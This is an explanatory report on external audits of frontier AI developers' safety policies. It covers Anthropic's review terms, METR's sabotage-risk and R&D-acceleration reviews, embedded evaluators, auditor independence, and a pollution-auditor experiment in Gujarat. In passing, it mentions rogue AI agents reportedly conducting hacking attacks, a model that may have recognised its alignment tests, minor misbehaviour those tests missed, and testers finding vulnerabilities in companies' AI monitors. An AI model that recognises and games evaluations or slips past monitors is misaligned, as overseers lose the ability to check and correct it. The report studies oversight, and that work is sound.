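A court order could hurt a developer more than any of these fines. SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its own framework, so a developer could pay and keep selling the model. In its November suit, California asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Florida has asked for a temporary order stopping OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted either request, OpenAI would have to follow terms it hadn't written and couldn't change without the court's permission.

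## Can outsiders check whether a policy was followed?

Investigators with subpoenas had trouble finding out what OpenAI did in July. Most people who want to check a safety policy can't issue subpoenas, so they depend on external audits that the company agrees to. An auditor can ask whether the company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each question needs different access, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

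| Question | What the auditor needs | What a clean result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedures? | Dated documents, approval records, logs and private talks with staff | Staff took the required steps in the cases the auditor checked | Whether those steps reduce the risk |
| Do the safeguards work? | The models, filters and monitors, with permission to attack them | These testers didn't get through in the time they had | Whether more skilled or patient attackers would |
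| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | All of the above, plus results for unreleased models and the company's own reasoning | Informed outsiders agree with the company | Whether everyone missed the same danger, and how much risk the public would accept |

Procedural rules are the easiest to check. The public couldn't tell whether OpenAI broke its 30-minute rule in September, but an auditor could look up the alert's priority in the log.

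Auditors rarely have time to review every decision. Suppose a company made 200 decisions last year to let staff use a new model, and skipped the required review in four of them. An auditor who checks 20 of the decisions at random has about a 65% chance of missing all four. Checking 100 lowers that to about 6%. If the company chooses which files the auditor sees, a clean result is much weaker evidence of compliance than either figure suggests.

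Even full access does not clarify a badly worded rule. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to choose an interpretation of OpenAI's rule before checking whether the company had followed it.

### Reviews of procedure alone

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent party regularly assess whether a developer follows its own policy. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy and how the company carries it out are good enough for the risks. The proposal covers who could do the compliance review and when, what information they could use, how they could judge compliance, what they could disclose, and how a breach could affect decisions about a model.

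What the public gets from an outside review depends heavily on how the review is designed. At the cheap end, an accounting firm could read the company's documents once a year and announce only that it had finished. At the other end, a team that includes AI specialists could search the logs, question staff in private before each major release, and publish every breach it finds. Deeper access costs more and gives secrets more ways to leak. Disclosure rules matter at least as much as access, because a company that has to reveal only that a review took place could get a terrible result and still advertise the review.

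Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to reviews of this kind before the proposal. Under its current policy, Anthropic will have a third party check about once a year whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that risk reports appeared on time, that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version, and that the board got its quarterly updates on suspected breaches, but would not assess whether the reports' conclusions were correct.

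Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result of this annual review, which is strange because a list of missed deadlines and skipped briefings would reveal few trade secrets. It has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for outsiders who review its risk reports, but doesn't clearly apply them to this review.

### Anthropic's terms for reviewing risk

The policy's other kind of outside review deals with the risk itself. It is mandatory only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare that the redactions go that far. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold.

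Anthropic could argue from its November statements about that threshold that it has no highly capable model yet, and that no review is therefore mandatory. An outside expert should still review the next risk report, because the company's plans for this stage include such a review. The Trust can also request a review of any report, although that review may stay private.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and getting the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous abilities, including how such tests can give misleading results. Review teams should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue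 and success. This rule is weak, because a firm that earned most of its income from AI developers could still qualify.

The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the two executives have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, and that it may require this later.

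The terms on publication are much better. Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also have to assess whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any hid information important to a disagreement. The terms don't require Anthropic to act on a bad review, or even to answer it.

### What METR found

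METR has published most of the detailed outside reviews so far. In its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model may have recognised some of the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

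A review in May by METR (2026) was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research.

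Anthropic revised both reports, and METR expected the public versions to reflect the changes. METR published a second review alongside each original review and recommended reading the original first. This is good practice because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes before anyone saw them and appear to have passed the first time.

These reviews improved the reports, but they would have been less useful for deciding whether to release the model. METR's confidence rested partly on what had happened since the release. If Anthropic had needed a reviewer's approval before the release, the reviewer wouldn't have had that evidence and might reasonably have said no.

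METR has also tested safeguards directly. According to its list of updates, one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and the work was published in March. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. These findings depend little on judgment, since a monitor either catches an attack or misses it. But if one or two people can find several vulnerabilities in three weeks, there are probably others.

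### The November disagreement

METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic so far is about the threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

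The same day, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI ability had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace, so the estimate falls just short, but the interval includes values well below and well above the threshold. The figures also run to October, so they can't show whether the threshold was met in July.

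Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that, based on her colleagues' report and the text of the policy, the threshold appeared to have "already" been passed.

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had its own data and had been working on its own analysis. Co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR on 5 November, agreeing with many of its conclusions and promising a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But without METR, investors would have had no outside estimate to compare with the announcement in the prospectus.

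METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers still couldn't examine it. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions except where METR noted them.

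McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would help other developers speed up too. The argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its profits would make it too. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, though how much of one depends on METR.

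METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models, which it could lose if it offended them. Bringing in outsiders also carries a security risk. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but developers still have some reason to be careful about what they share with outside assessors.

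### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators embedded this way can follow a model through training and talk to the people building it, while other outside testers usually see it only shortly before release.

Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, was awkward. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose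 sales by writing a damning report, even if none of its staff owns Anthropic shares.

METR followed on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

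Few other evaluators will get these terms at first. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
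- At the highest level, where METR is, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six people may be too few to do that. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the access but compares the team with the large groups of examiners who work inside big banks. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This fits the sampling example above, in which a small team would probably miss a real breach and report a clean result.

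OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

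thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it considers necessary for a particular study, which is not the same as the access an employee has. thezvi accepts that this may satisfy the White House accord, and notes that OpenAI cited the accord and didn't mention the earlier pledge. He seems right about the gap, though OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen the access later.

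Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This restriction matters a lot for checking whether a policy was followed, even though OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had skipped a required test, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined, and how this limited its conclusions.

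### Who counts as independent?

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define what qualifies an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, she writes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it is judging, or define the task so narrowly that the main risks fall outside it.

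She recommends minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and independent checks on their work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if developers had to hire accredited firms. The gap she describes is still real, and Anthropic's choice of Accenture is a good example. Her remedy suits checks of procedure better than assessments of risk, since few accredited auditors could have produced METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

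Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report their misconduct. Customers and journalists could then find out who an auditor was, and an auditor caught writing dishonest reports would have more trouble finding a new client. But enrolment wouldn't show that an auditor was competent. The registry also wouldn't require developers to commission audits, which SB 53 leaves optional, or stop them from choosing and paying their own auditors.

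### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experiment on that last problem took place in Gujarat, India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

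For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system. Independent engineers revisited some plants in both groups soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit it had broken. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the false reports came mostly from the incentives rather than a lack of skill.

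Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate figures.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeated measurements. It also depended on conditions that don't exist in AI. Gujarat had a regulator that could punish polluters, and without one, honest audits might have had little effect on pollution. An engineer can measure dust in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will deceive its developer. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign at random, while only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and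 most of them already work with the companies.

Some of the design would still transfer. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and set their fees. A second team could check the first team's results by repeating a sample of its tests on the same version of a model, or by pulling the same logs. METR already avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back.
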